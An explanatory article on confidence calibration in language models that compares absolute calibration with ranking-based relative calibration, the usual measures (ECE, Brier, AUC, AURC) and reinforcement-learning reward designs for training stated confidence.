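# Relative calibration: should a model's correct answers receive higher confidence than its incorrect ones?

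## Two ways to judge a model's confidence

A large language model's wrong answers read as fluently as its right ones. Researchers therefore try to give each answer a confidence score, a number meant to rise with the chance that the answer is correct. A hospital could use these scores to decide which answers to accept and which to send to a doctor. A program that generates many answers to one question could use them to pick the best.

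A model's confidence scores can be judged on absolute calibration or relative calibration. Scores have good absolute calibration if they match how often the model is right, so that about 70% of the answers with 70% confidence are correct. They have good relative calibration if correct answers score higher than incorrect ones, whatever the actual numbers are. A forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain every day, in a town where it rains on 30% of days, has perfect absolute calibration but no relative calibration, because rainy days get the same forecast as dry ones.

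Since 2025, several groups have trained language models for one or both of these properties, and they disagree about which is worth training for. The disagreement is partly about substance and partly due to groups using the same names for different scores, definitions and measures.

### Where the number comes from

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for one. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) compared several prompts for doing this. The simplest asked the model to read the question, answer it and give its confidence in the answer. Another showed the model the finished answer in a fresh session and asked how likely it was to be correct. The models of that time, including GPT-4 and LLaMA 2, mostly gave scores between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. Many answers therefore get exactly the same score, which makes them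 hard to rank.

Perplexity needs no question. At each step the model computes a probability for the token it writes, and perplexity condenses these probabilities into one number. For an answer $o$ of $|o|$ tokens,

$$\mathrm{PPL}(o)=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o|}\log \pi(o_t\mid o_{<t})\Big),$$

where $\pi(o_t\mid o_{<t})$ is the probability of token $t$ given the tokens before it (and the question). If every token had probability 1, perplexity is 1; if every token had probability one half, it is 2. Low perplexity counts as high confidence. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, prefer it because it costs no extra computation and does not depend on the wording of a prompt. Its weakness is that it measures how expected the words were, and a false sentence can consist of expected words. Xiong and colleagues give the example of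 a sentence tracing chocolate milk to brown cows, in which each word follows naturally from the last.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict correctness from a model's hidden states, the long lists of intermediate numbers the network computes while producing a token. *A Survey of Confidence Estimation and Calibration in Large Language Models* (Geng, Cai and colleagues, 2023) describes an early case in which Kadavath and colleagues sampled several answers to each question, marked them, and trained a classifier on the network's activations to predict whether the model would answer correctly. This method requires labelled examples and access to the model's internals, and the survey cites evidence that probes work poorly on statements with negations.

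Other confidence scores exist, chiefly the share of repeated samples that agree on one answer, but no score can substitute for another. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that one model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated stated percentages, or the reverse. A claim that a model "is calibrated" therefore means little unless it specifies the score. The scores also differ in how well they separate right answers from wrong ones. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), stated confidence scored 0.53 to 0.60 on this measure, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while rescaled token probabilities scored 0.63 to 0.75.

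### What each property demands

Geng and colleagues write absolute calibration as

$$P\big(\hat y=y \mid \mathrm{conf}(x,\hat y)=q\big)=q,$$

with $x$ the question, $\hat y$ the model's answer and $y$ the true one. Among answers with confidence $q$, a share $q$ must be correct, and this must hold for every value of $q$ in use. It is a condition on groups. Nothing in it helps to pick out the three wrong answers among ten that all carry 70%. It also presupposes that the score is a probability in the first place, which perplexity is not: a perplexity of 1.3 has no matching rate of success until somebody maps it to one.

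For relative calibration the literature has two definitions, and they are easy to confuse. Geng and colleagues order answers by their *probability* of being right:

$$\mathrm{conf}(x_i,\hat y_i)\le \mathrm{conf}(x_j,\hat y_j)\iff P(\hat y_i=y_i\mid x_i)\le P(\hat y_j=y_j\mid x_j).$$

Wang and colleagues order them by whether they *turned out* right. With $f$ the confidence score, $o_i$ and $o_j$ two responses to a question $q$, and $R$ equal to 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one, they require

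$$f(q,o_i)\le f(q,o_j)\iff R_i\le R_j.$$

(Taken literally this also forces all correct responses to share a single score, since equal marks would imply equal confidence. The measure that Wang and colleagues go on to use makes no such demand.)

The two definitions disagree when the available information can't settle whether an answer is right. Suppose that half of a model's answers have an 80% chance of being right, the other half have a 60% chance, and nothing else distinguishes them. A system that reports exactly 80% and 60% is perfect by the survey's definition. It falls well short of perfect by Wang and colleagues' definition, because some of the 80% answers are wrong and some of the 60% answers are right. In a random pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, the correct one receives higher confidence only about 62% of the time, counting ties as half, and no score based on the same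 information could do better.

Which definition fits depends on whether one is given a finished answer or only the question. A finished answer to an arithmetic problem is either right or wrong, so its probability of being right is 1 or 0 and the two definitions coincide. One of the theoretical guarantees that Wang and colleagues borrow assumes this. Given only the question, the probability can fall between 0 and 1. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) ties the difference to when a model states its confidence. Before reasoning, the model can only estimate how often it would solve such a question, whereas after reasoning it can take its particular answer into account.

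The choice of definition also determines how to measure success. For the definition based on probability, *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) used Spearman's rank correlation between confidence and the model's chance of answering each question correctly. For stated confidence, the correlations ranged from 0.02 to 0.72 across three models and seven datasets. A reinforcement learning objective can directly use only the definition based on outcomes, because an automatic checker marks each answer correct or incorrect rather than giving a probability.

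Many researchers would not call either version calibration. In the older statistical usage, described in *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026), a model that ranks patients correctly by risk but overstates every risk has good *discrimination* and poor *calibration*. The paper cites a review that found discrimination reported for 63% of predictive models and calibration for only 36%. Most writers on language models keep this distinction. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) and *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) both separate "calibrated" scores from "discriminative" ones. Xiong and colleagues, and later Finlay and colleagues, use the term "failure prediction". Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that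 a measure of order is not a measure of calibration and is less useful for deployment.

The looser usage is still common. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes a well-calibrated model as one that is more confident when correct and less confident when incorrect, and *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses "calibration" for the ordering of several responses to one prompt. This usage can mislead non-specialists. When Wang and colleagues report that their method improves calibration by up to 15%, the figure refers to ordering and doesn't show that the model's percentages became more reliable.

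### Ten answers and four measures

A system can have either property without the other. For example, two systems answer the same ten questions, and each gets six right. System A gives every answer a confidence of 0.6. System B gives each correct answer 0.99 and each wrong one 0.95.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the usual measure of absolute calibration. One sorts the $N$ answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its bin:

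$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

All of System A's answers fall in one bin, with confidence 0.6 and accuracy 0.6, so its ECE is 0. With ten equal bins, System B's answers also share one bin, from 0.9 to 1, where mean confidence is 0.974 and accuracy is 0.6, so its ECE is 0.374. Bins narrow enough to separate 0.95 from 0.99 would raise it to 0.386. The difference is small here, but the choice of bins can matter a good deal on real data, and both Geng and colleagues and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense list this among ECE's faults. System A illustrates a worse fault. Finlay and colleagues warn that a model that reports its average accuracy for every question can look well calibrated even though its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong.

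The Brier score does without bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one:

$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N (p_i-y_i)^2.$$

System A's Brier score is $(6\times 0.16+4\times 0.36)/10=0.24$. System B's penalty is almost zero on each correct answer and 0.9025 on each wrong one, which gives a score of about 0.361. Lower is better, so System A also does better on the Brier score, though its score is not perfect as it is under ECE. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster does best on average by stating the true probability. A low Brier score requires both confidence that matches accuracy and some ability to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

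The AUC, also written AUROC, is the standard measure when only the order of confidence scores matters. It is the probability that a randomly drawn correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn incorrect one, counting ties as half.

$$\mathrm{AUC}=P(s_i>s_j\mid y_i=1,\,y_j=0)+\tfrac12\,P(s_i=s_j\mid y_i=1,\,y_j=0).$$

Pairing each of the six correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gives 24 pairs. In System B, the correct answer has the higher confidence in all 24, so the AUC is 1. In System A, all 24 are ties, so the AUC is 0.5, which is also the average for random scores. A perfectly reversed order would give 0. AUC stands for "area under the curve". *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) shows this curve, which plots the share of correct answers at or above each confidence threshold against the share of incorrect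 answers at or above it.

The treatment of ties can change the AUC considerably. The formulas in Wang and colleagues and in *ChainUQ* (2026) use a strict inequality with no term for ties, so System A would get 0 instead of 0.5. Exact ties are rare when confidence is measured by perplexity but very common when it is stated as a percentage in multiples of five. In that case, two papers that treat ties differently can report different AUCs for identical behaviour.

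The last measure comes from selective prediction, the practice of answering only when confidence passes a threshold and abstaining otherwise. Coverage is the share of questions answered, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Lowering the threshold raises coverage and usually risk. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, summarise the whole trade-off with the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC):

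$$\mathrm{AURC}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}R_{(i)},$$

where $R_{(i)}$ is the error rate among the $i$ most confident answers. For System B the first six error rates are zero, and the remaining four are 1/7, 2/8, 3/9 and 4/10. They average to 0.113 over the ten levels. The formula assumes that no two scores are equal, so for System A one has to break the ties at random. The expected error rate is then 0.4 at every level of coverage, and so is the AURC.

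System B's AURC is above zero even though its order is perfect, because it still gets four questions wrong when it answers all ten. AURC depends on accuracy as well as order, so a model can lower it just by making fewer mistakes. To correct for accuracy, *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) reports how far a model's AURC exceeds that of an ideal order, in which all the wrong answers are dropped before any right one. In the example, the excess is 0 for System B and 0.287 for System A.

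| System | ECE | Brier | AUC | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 0.6 for every answer | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| B: 0.99 if correct, 0.95 if wrong | 0.374 | 0.361 | 1 | 0.113 |
| B after rescaling: 0.95 if correct, 0.05 if wrong | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 1 | 0.113 |

The bottom row shows the results for System B after applying a strictly increasing function to its scores that maps 0.95 to 0.05 and 0.99 to 0.95. ECE and the Brier score improve greatly, but AUC and AURC stay the same, as they do under any strictly increasing function. *proxymate* (2026), a statistical paper on proxy estimates, gives a short proof. If $h$ is strictly increasing, then $s_i>s_j$ exactly when $h(s_i)>h(s_j)$, so every pair keeps its order and the share of correctly ordered pairs does not change.

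The word "strictly" matters because a function with flat stretches merges different scores into ties. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) states that non-decreasing functions, including those with flat stretches, cannot raise the AUC. This is true if ties count as zero, but not always if they count as one half. In that case, merging a wrong answer at 0.7 with a correct one at 0.6 raises that pair's contribution from zero to one half.

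System A cannot be fixed this way. It gives every answer the same confidence score, so any function of that score is also the same for every answer, and separating the right answers from the wrong ones requires new information. System B's problem is milder, but it still matters. Someone who doesn't know how its scores relate to accuracy, and accepts every answer scored above 0.9, will accept all four errors.

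Real scores tend to resemble a weaker System B. *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing* (2026), an audit of groups of language models that deliberate together, examined 23,391 candidate answers with stated confidence. The AUC was 0.721, so the order was usable. But mean confidence was 0.790 while accuracy was 0.518, with an ECE of 0.278 and a Brier score of 0.302. A constant score of 0.518 would have done better on both measures, with an ECE of zero and a Brier score of about 0.250, even though it can't separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

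Del and colleagues found similar AUCs for three open reasoning models (models that write out a long chain of thought before answering). With one sample per question, the AUC of stated confidence averaged 0.71 on mathematics, 0.74 on other scientific and technical subjects and 0.69 on the humanities, with law lowest at 0.57. They did not report ECE because, they argued, stated percentages are so often too high or too low that only their order is worth studying.

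### How training by right and wrong works

Reinforcement learning trains a model by making the actions that earned a higher reward more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the action is an answer to a question with a checkable solution, often in mathematics or programming, and the reward is automatically set to 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not.

Most of the experiments on confidence build on one RLVR algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Earlier practice trained a second network, about as large as the model itself, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO replaces it with a comparison among several attempts at the same question. *DeepSeekMath* still left the marking to a trained reward model; in RLVR the automatic check takes over that job. One round goes like this:

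1. The current model writes a group of $G$ attempts, or rollouts, at one question. *DeepSeekMath* used 64.
2. The checker gives each rollout its mark $R_i$.
3. The algorithm turns each mark into an advantage, a positive or negative weight, by comparing it with the group's average.
4. An update makes every token of a rollout with positive advantage more likely and every token of a rollout with negative advantage less likely, with a limit on how far a single update can push.

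The advantage of rollout $i$ is

$$A_i=R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G),$$

which the original algorithm then divides by the group's standard deviation, $\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)$. Take eight rollouts, seven correct and one wrong. The mean is 0.875, so each correct rollout has an advantage of +0.125 and the wrong one −0.875. Division by the standard deviation, here about 0.33, turns these into +0.38 and −2.65. In a group that splits four to four, the advantages are ±0.5 before division and ±1 after it.

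In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) object to dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards because it gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always or nearly never solves, a distortion they call difficulty bias. Their variant, Dr. GRPO, only subtracts the mean reward. It also drops GRPO's division by response length, because that division softens the penalty on long wrong answers.

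*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, goes further and says the division makes lopsided groups count for more than even ones. That is true of the single rollout that differs from the rest, but not of the group as a whole. Measured by the summed sizes of all eight advantages, the seven-to-one group counts 44% as much as the even group before the division and 66% as much after it. Wang and colleagues and Finlay and colleagues both leave the division out of their experiments.

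If all the rollouts in a group receive the same mark, every advantage is zero and, as Luo and colleagues note, the model learns nothing from the question. Some variants exclude such groups from training. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) describes DAPO, a widely used variant, as doing this.

This procedure does not use the model's stated confidence. Two correct rollouts for the same question receive the same advantage whether the model stated 55% or 99%, and a wrong answer at 99% is penalized no more than one at 10%. Yu and colleagues observe that a confident wrong guess also receives the same reward as an abstention. Training confidence requires changing either the reward or the advantage computed from it, and Wang and colleagues argue that leaving both unchanged makes confidence worse at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones.

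## The case for ranking correct answers above incorrect ones

Supporters of relative calibration argue that many decisions need only a ranking of answers by confidence, that some confidence scores have no probability scale, that training already produces right and wrong answers to compare, and that a ranking is easier to learn than correct confidence values. Luo and colleagues put the case most bluntly, writing that for a model that should know when to abstain, "[absolute] calibration is neither sufficient nor necessary".

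### Decisions that need only an order

Suppose a hospital can have doctors check only a fifth of a model's answers. It sends them the least confident fifth, and it doesn't need to know whether those answers have a 40% or a 90% chance of being right. System B from the ten-answer example has an ECE of 0.374, but its two least confident answers are both wrong, so sending them to doctors raises accuracy from 60% on all ten answers to 75% on the remaining eight. With System A, which has an ECE of 0, the hospital has to pick two answers at random, and accuracy on the remaining eight stays at 60% on average.

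The same reasoning applies when a small model passes a fixed number of hard questions to a larger one. Wang and colleagues add two other cases, training schemes that focus on the questions a model is least sure of and programs that choose among several attempts. A fixed share is also easy to enforce when questions arrive one at a time. The operator sets the cut-off at the score below which a fifth of past answers fell. Nobody has to grade those answers, but the new questions have to resemble the old ones.

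Guaranteeing an error rate is harder, because a ranking gives the hospital an order for accepting answers but not a point at which to stop. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that with perfect absolute calibration, accepting only answers with confidence above 0.8 would keep the error rate below 20%. With a ranking alone, someone has to mark a sample of answers to find the cut-off. In their test on MedQA, a set of medical examination questions, they aimed for 75% accuracy, chose the cut-off on 1,272 marked questions and applied it to another 1,273. They also warn that training for a better AURC doesn't guarantee higher coverage at any particular error rate, because AURC averages over all levels of coverage.

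Ranking answers by confidence is also not enough for decisions that involve trade-offs. Whether an answer is worth a doctor's time depends on how likely it is to be wrong, which its rank doesn't show. Nor does ranking each model's answers separately make confidence comparable between models. If System B gives a wrong answer at 0.95 and another model gives the right answer at 0.9, choosing the more confident model picks the wrong answer, even if each model ranks its own answers perfectly.

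### Choosing among attempts

The simplest argument for ranking correct answers above incorrect ones comes from choosing between two attempts at the same question, one right and one wrong. If a program picks the attempt with the higher confidence, and picks at random when the scores are equal, its chance of picking the right one is by definition the AUC for that question.

In practice the program doesn't know that exactly one attempt is right. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability $p$, both are right with probability $p^2$ and exactly one is right with probability $2p(1-p)$. The accuracy of the more confident attempt is therefore

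$$p^2+2p(1-p)\,\mathrm{AUC}=p+2p(1-p)\big(\mathrm{AUC}-\tfrac12\big).$$

For $p=0.6$, an AUC of 0.5 leaves accuracy at 60%, an AUC of 0.6 raises it to 64.8%, and a perfect AUC raises it to 84%. In the remaining 16% of cases, both attempts are wrong, so no confidence score can be used to select a correct answer.

The AUC in this formula compares attempts at one question. An AUC computed over a whole dataset also includes pairs from different questions, so it can be high just because the model is more confident on easy questions. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, measured the same-question version. They sampled 30 responses to each question from nine open models on four reasoning datasets, then counted how often a right response had higher confidence than a wrong response to the same question.

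They tested four confidence scores. The model stated two of them, one as either 0 or 1 and the other as a number from 0 to 100. The third was the probability of the response, averaged over its tokens. For the fourth, P(True), the model marks its own answer 0 or 1, and the score is the probability it gives to 1.

| Confidence score | ECE after rescaling | Right response more confident | Responses saved in voting |
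|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 10% |
| Stated, 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 30% |
| Response probability | 0.090 | 59.0% | 31% |
| P(True) | 0.030 | 62.3% | 46% |

The last column compares a vote weighted by confidence with a plain majority vote. With P(True), a weighted vote over ten responses was as accurate as a plain vote over 18.6. The score with the best ECE was the least useful for choosing answers, while ranking the four scores by their success on same-question pairs matched their order of usefulness. But four scores are few, and a low ECE did not always go with poor selection, since P(True) had the second-best ECE and was the most useful. Even P(True) ranked only 62.3% of same-question pairs correctly, which is not far above chance. On a question that a model solves 60% of the time, the formula above gives a gain of about six percentage points for that success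 rate.

With more than two attempts, the AUC no longer determines how often the top pick is right. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a question, five right and five wrong, which gives 25 pairs of one right and one wrong attempt. In one ordering, a wrong attempt comes first, followed by the five right ones and then the other four wrong ones. In another, four right attempts come first, followed by the five wrong ones and then the last right one. Both orderings rank the right attempt higher in 20 of the 25 pairs, for an AUC of 0.8, but the top pick is wrong in the first ordering and right in the second. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) reports the accuracy of the top pick separately from the AUC and treats it as the primary measure. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) analyses repeated sampling using the whole ROC curve, not just the area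 under it, along with the quality of the model that generates the attempts.

Taking the most confident attempt may not be the best strategy. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) compared three ways of choosing an answer from 16 attempts at each question in TriviaQA, a trivia benchmark. The most confident attempt was right 77.75% of the time, compared with 78.59% for a majority vote, which ignores confidence, and 79.05% for a confidence-weighted vote. These differences are small.

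Weighted voting depends on the size of the confidence scores as well as their order. If one attempt gives answer X with confidence 0.9 and two give answer Y with confidence 0.5 each, Y wins by 1.0 to 0.9. Lowering both 0.5s to 0.4 keeps the order, but X now wins by 0.9 to 0.8. Taubenfeld and colleagues adjust the scale by weighting each response $i$ in proportion to $\exp(c_i/T)$, where $c_i$ is its confidence. A very large $T$ reproduces the majority vote, and a $T$ near zero counts only the most confident response. They tuned $T$ for each model and confidence score on a tenth of the questions, which raised the saving for P(True) from 32% to 46%. The weights had to be on a suitable scale, though they did not have to be probabilities of being right.

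### Scores without a probability scale

Wang and colleagues rank answers by perplexity, and they call absolute calibration "ill-defined" for it because perplexity is not a probability. Inverting perplexity gives the average probability per token, which is between 0 and 1. If every token in a 200-token answer has probability 0.95, that average is 0.95, while the probability of the whole answer is about 0.000035. Neither number is the probability that the answer is correct.

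Other scores have the same difficulty. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Language Models*, compared several of them on GPT-3.5's answers to TriviaQA. Semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning, could exceed 100, while two other scores always lay between 0 and 1. ECE cannot compare scores with such different ranges, so the researchers proposed a test of order called rank-calibration. With $U$ the uncertainty of an answer and $\mathrm{reg}(u)$ the average correctness of answers whose uncertainty is $u$, they require for every $u$ that

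$$P(U\le u)=P\big(\mathrm{reg}(U)\ge \mathrm{reg}(u)\big).$$

An answer among the 10% least uncertain should then also be among the 10% with the highest expected correctness. Like absolute calibration, this condition can be met by a score that doesn't separate correct answers from incorrect ones. If all answers have the same uncertainty, they also have the same expected correctness, so the condition holds.

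Huang and colleagues also found that the AUC can depend on the cutoff for counting an answer as correct. The AUC requires each answer to be marked right or wrong, but they graded answers by how closely the wording matched a reference. The negative log-likelihood, a relative of perplexity, looked worse than the other scores when the cutoff was below 0.2 and better than all of them when it was above 0.8. Training with an automatic checker avoids this problem because its marks are already 0 or 1.

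The argument from perplexity is sound, but it no longer applies once someone maps perplexity to a success rate, and it gives no reason to prefer ranking for scores that are meant as probabilities from the start. Luo and colleagues and *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* both train stated confidence, so their case for ranking needs a different argument.

### Comparisons that training already produces

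GRPO samples $G$ rollouts for each question. If $k$ of them are correct, they form $k(G-k)$ pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. Eight rollouts give 16 pairs if they split evenly and seven if only one is wrong. *Ranking-Aware Calibration* stresses that these comparisons need no extra labels and keep the difficulty of the question largely constant. Across questions, a model can improve its ranking by lowering its confidence on questions that look hard. It can't rank two attempts at the same question this way, so the score has to reflect the quality of each attempt.

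A reward that penalizes the squared gap between confidence and mark saves just as many labels as ranking does, because it uses the same marks from the same rollouts. The only advantage of the pairs over this reward is that they control for difficulty.

Some of the worst errors also have no correct answer to be paired with. If a model solves a question 5% of the time, about 66% of its groups of eight rollouts contain no correct answer. The ranking loss in *Ranking-Aware Calibration* is then zero, even if the model states 99% confidence in every wrong answer. A squared penalty would still be smaller for less confident answers.

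Finer comparisons take more computation. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compares different points within one chain of reasoning. An automatic checker can't grade half-finished reasoning, so the model finishes the answer several times from each point, and the share of correct completions becomes that point's grade.

Historically, this kind of training comes from image classification. Moon, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence-Aware Learning for Deep Neural Networks*, distinguished calibration from what they called ordinal ranking, and defined a perfect ranking by each answer's probability of being right, as Geng and colleagues later did for language models. A classifier gives only one answer per image, so they had no rival attempts to compare and paired different images instead. To estimate how likely the classifier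 was to get image $i$ right, they used $c_i$, the share of times it had done so during training. For two images with confidences $\kappa_i$ and $\kappa_j$, their Correctness Ranking Loss is

$$\mathcal L_{CR}=\max\big(0,\,-g(c_i,c_j)(\kappa_i-\kappa_j)+|c_i-c_j|\big),$$

where $g$ is 1 if $c_i>c_j$, −1 if $c_i<c_j$ and 0 if they are equal. If the classifier got one image right 90% of the time and another 40% of the time, the loss disappears only when its confidence in the first is at least 0.5 higher.

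Moon and colleagues added this loss to ordinary training. For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, AURC fell from 0.0091 to 0.0060 while accuracy stayed at about 94%. ECE also fell, from 4.5% to 1.2%, though better ranking alone would not be expected to lower it. The gap that the loss requires may explain this drop, because it ties differences in confidence to differences in success rate.

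### A weaker demand

*Ranking-Aware Calibration* describes its ranking objective as "weaker" than pushing each confidence score towards 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. It also objects to using 0 and 1 as targets for a probability. The ranking objective is weaker in this comparison because scores of exactly 1 and 0 rank the answers perfectly, but so do many other scores, including System B's 0.99 and 0.95. Ranking is not weaker than absolute calibration, however, since System A is calibrated without ranking its answers correctly and System B does the reverse.

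The losses that researchers use also require a minimum gap in confidence, not just the right order. In *Ranking-Aware Calibration*, a correct answer's confidence has to exceed a wrong one's by at least 0.05. A correct answer at 0.80 and a wrong one at 0.78 are in the right order but still incur a loss.

Supporters expect the weaker demand of ranking correct answers above incorrect ones to interfere less with learning to answer than a penalty on each confidence score would. Wang, Zuo and colleagues argue that such a penalty adds a noisy target only loosely related to the correctness reward. When they combined GRPO with a Brier penalty and varied its weight, accuracy and ECE traded off against each other, and no weight consistently improved both.

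Direct comparisons are less favourable to ranking. *Ranking-Aware Calibration* found that adding only the ranking loss raised accuracy by 3 to 12 percentage points in three vision-language models, but it did not compare that loss with a squared penalty. Wang, Zuo and colleagues did, on three mathematics benchmarks. A Brier penalty on the final answer was the most accurate of their four variants on all three, at 56.4%, 49.6% and 36.6%. Their margin reward on the final answer scored about four points lower each time. This result tests ranking only imperfectly, because the margin reward favours high confidence on correct answers without directly comparing them with wrong ones. Their full method, which does compare better and worse points in the reasoning, came within a point of the Brier variant's accuracy on every benchmark, without exceeding it, and had a much lower ECE.

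## The case for matching confidence to the frequency of being right

Supporters of absolute calibration begin with decisions in which the harm from a mistake varies. Suppose a right answer gains one point, a wrong answer loses nine, and an abstention scores zero. If an answer has a chance $q$ of being right, giving it gains $q-9(1-q)$ points on average, which is positive only when $q$ is above 0.9. Someone who knows only how the answers rank by confidence can't tell which of them pass 0.9, or whether any do.

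Take 100 answers, half with an 80% chance of being right and half with a 40% chance. The best policy depends on what a wrong answer costs:

| Cost of a wrong answer | Threshold for answering | Points if all 100 are given | Points if only the 80% half is given | Points if none are given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 40 | 35 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 20 | 30 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −300 | −50 | 0 |

The answers have the same order in every row, but the best policy changes from giving all of them to giving half and then to giving none.

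In the ten-answer example, with nine points lost for each mistake, a user who accepts every answer above 0.9 ends with −30 points using System B and zero using System A. After rescaling, the user earns six points with System B. Someone with marked examples could rescale the numbers after training, but supporters of absolute calibration want the model's confidence numbers to be usable from the start.

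### Thresholds in the prompt

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues turned this arithmetic into a rule for quizzes in a *Nature* paper of 2026, which Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, build on. The quiz names a threshold $t$. A right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$, so the expected gain from answering is

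$$q-\frac{t}{1-t}(1-q)=\frac{q-t}{1-t}.$$

This is positive exactly when $q>t$. At $t=0.5$ a mistake costs one point, and at $t=0.9$ it costs nine.

He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trained models to follow such a threshold when the user writes it in the prompt. The model answers or abstains without stating its confidence. Wu and colleagues had tried this earlier with the same rewards, but their model behaved much the same at every threshold. He, He and colleagues attribute this to GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation. In a group of four wrong answers and four abstentions, the advantages before the division are ±0.5 at a threshold of 0.5 and ±4.5 at a threshold of 0.9. The division turns both into ±1, so the size of the penalty has no effect. This was the normal case in training because most groups contained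 only one or two different rewards.

He and colleagues dropped the division and shrank the rewards at high thresholds to keep training stable. For a 4-billion-parameter model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the abstention rate from about 19% to 49%, averaged over eight benchmarks. Accuracy on the answered questions rose from about 68% to 81%, which is still about nine points below the 90% that a user requests by setting the threshold to 0.9.

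### Learning a probability from marks of 0 and 1

A stated confidence can serve every threshold at once if it is a true probability. Training has to produce that probability from marks that are only ever 0 or 1, and *Ranking-Aware Calibration* objects that such a mark "is not itself a well-calibrated probability target". That is true of any single mark. But a squared penalty doesn't drive confidence to 0 or 1 unless the model can tell which mark is coming. If an answer is right with probability $q$ and the model states confidence $c$, the expected penalty is

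$$q(1-c)^2+(1-q)c^2=(c-q)^2+q(1-q).$$

The last term doesn't depend on $c$, and the first is zero only at $c=q$. Suppose ten answers look alike to the model and seven of them are right. A confidence of 1 for all ten gives an average penalty of 0.30, a confidence of 0.5 gives 0.25, and a confidence of 0.7 gives 0.21, the lowest possible. The penalty therefore favors a confidence of 0.7 without anyone having to supply that number.

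This property makes the squared penalty a proper scoring rule, but not every plausible penalty has it. If the penalty were the absolute difference between confidence and mark, its expected value in this example would be $0.7(1-c)+0.3c=0.7-0.4c$. The model would minimize this penalty by stating 100%, which is the fault that *Ranking-Aware Calibration* describes.

Part of the objection still holds. An individual mark is a noisy estimate of a probability, so training needs many of them. Finlay and colleagues reduce the noise for confidence stated before reasoning by using the share of correct rollouts as the target. For confidence stated after reasoning, they use the individual mark, because a shared target would give right and wrong answers the same confidence. *Ranking-Aware Calibration* also mentions partly correct answers. If a checker marks these as wrong, the model learns to predict the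 checker's verdict rather than the quality of the answer. A ranking loss has the same problem because it sorts answers by the same marks.

The squared penalty also has a direct connection to varying stakes. Tan and colleagues prove that averaging the quiz over many thresholds yields a proper scoring rule. For one simple case, let a right answer earn $1-t$ and a wrong one cost $t$, which leaves the cutoff at $t$. A model with confidence $c$ answers whenever $t<c$. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, a right answer earns

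$$\int_0^c(1-t)\,dt=c-\tfrac12c^2,$$

and a wrong answer costs $\int_0^c t\,dt=\tfrac12c^2$. Doubling both gives $1-(1-c)^2$ for a right answer and $-c^2$ for a wrong one. A model that maximizes this reward is preparing for a user whose threshold could be anything.

### Why accuracy still pays

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, reached the same reward by another route. They took the usual mark for correctness, $y$, and subtracted the squared penalty:

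$$R=y-(c-y)^2.$$

They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The obvious worry is that the model could avoid the penalty by giving answers that are certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence in them. With the penalty alone, that would be a perfect strategy. With the mark for correctness added, a model that honestly states $c=q$ expects

$$q-q(1-q)=q^2.$$

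A deliberately wrong answer scores 0, so an honest attempt with any chance of being correct has a higher expected score. Of two possible answers, the one more likely to be correct always has the higher expected score.

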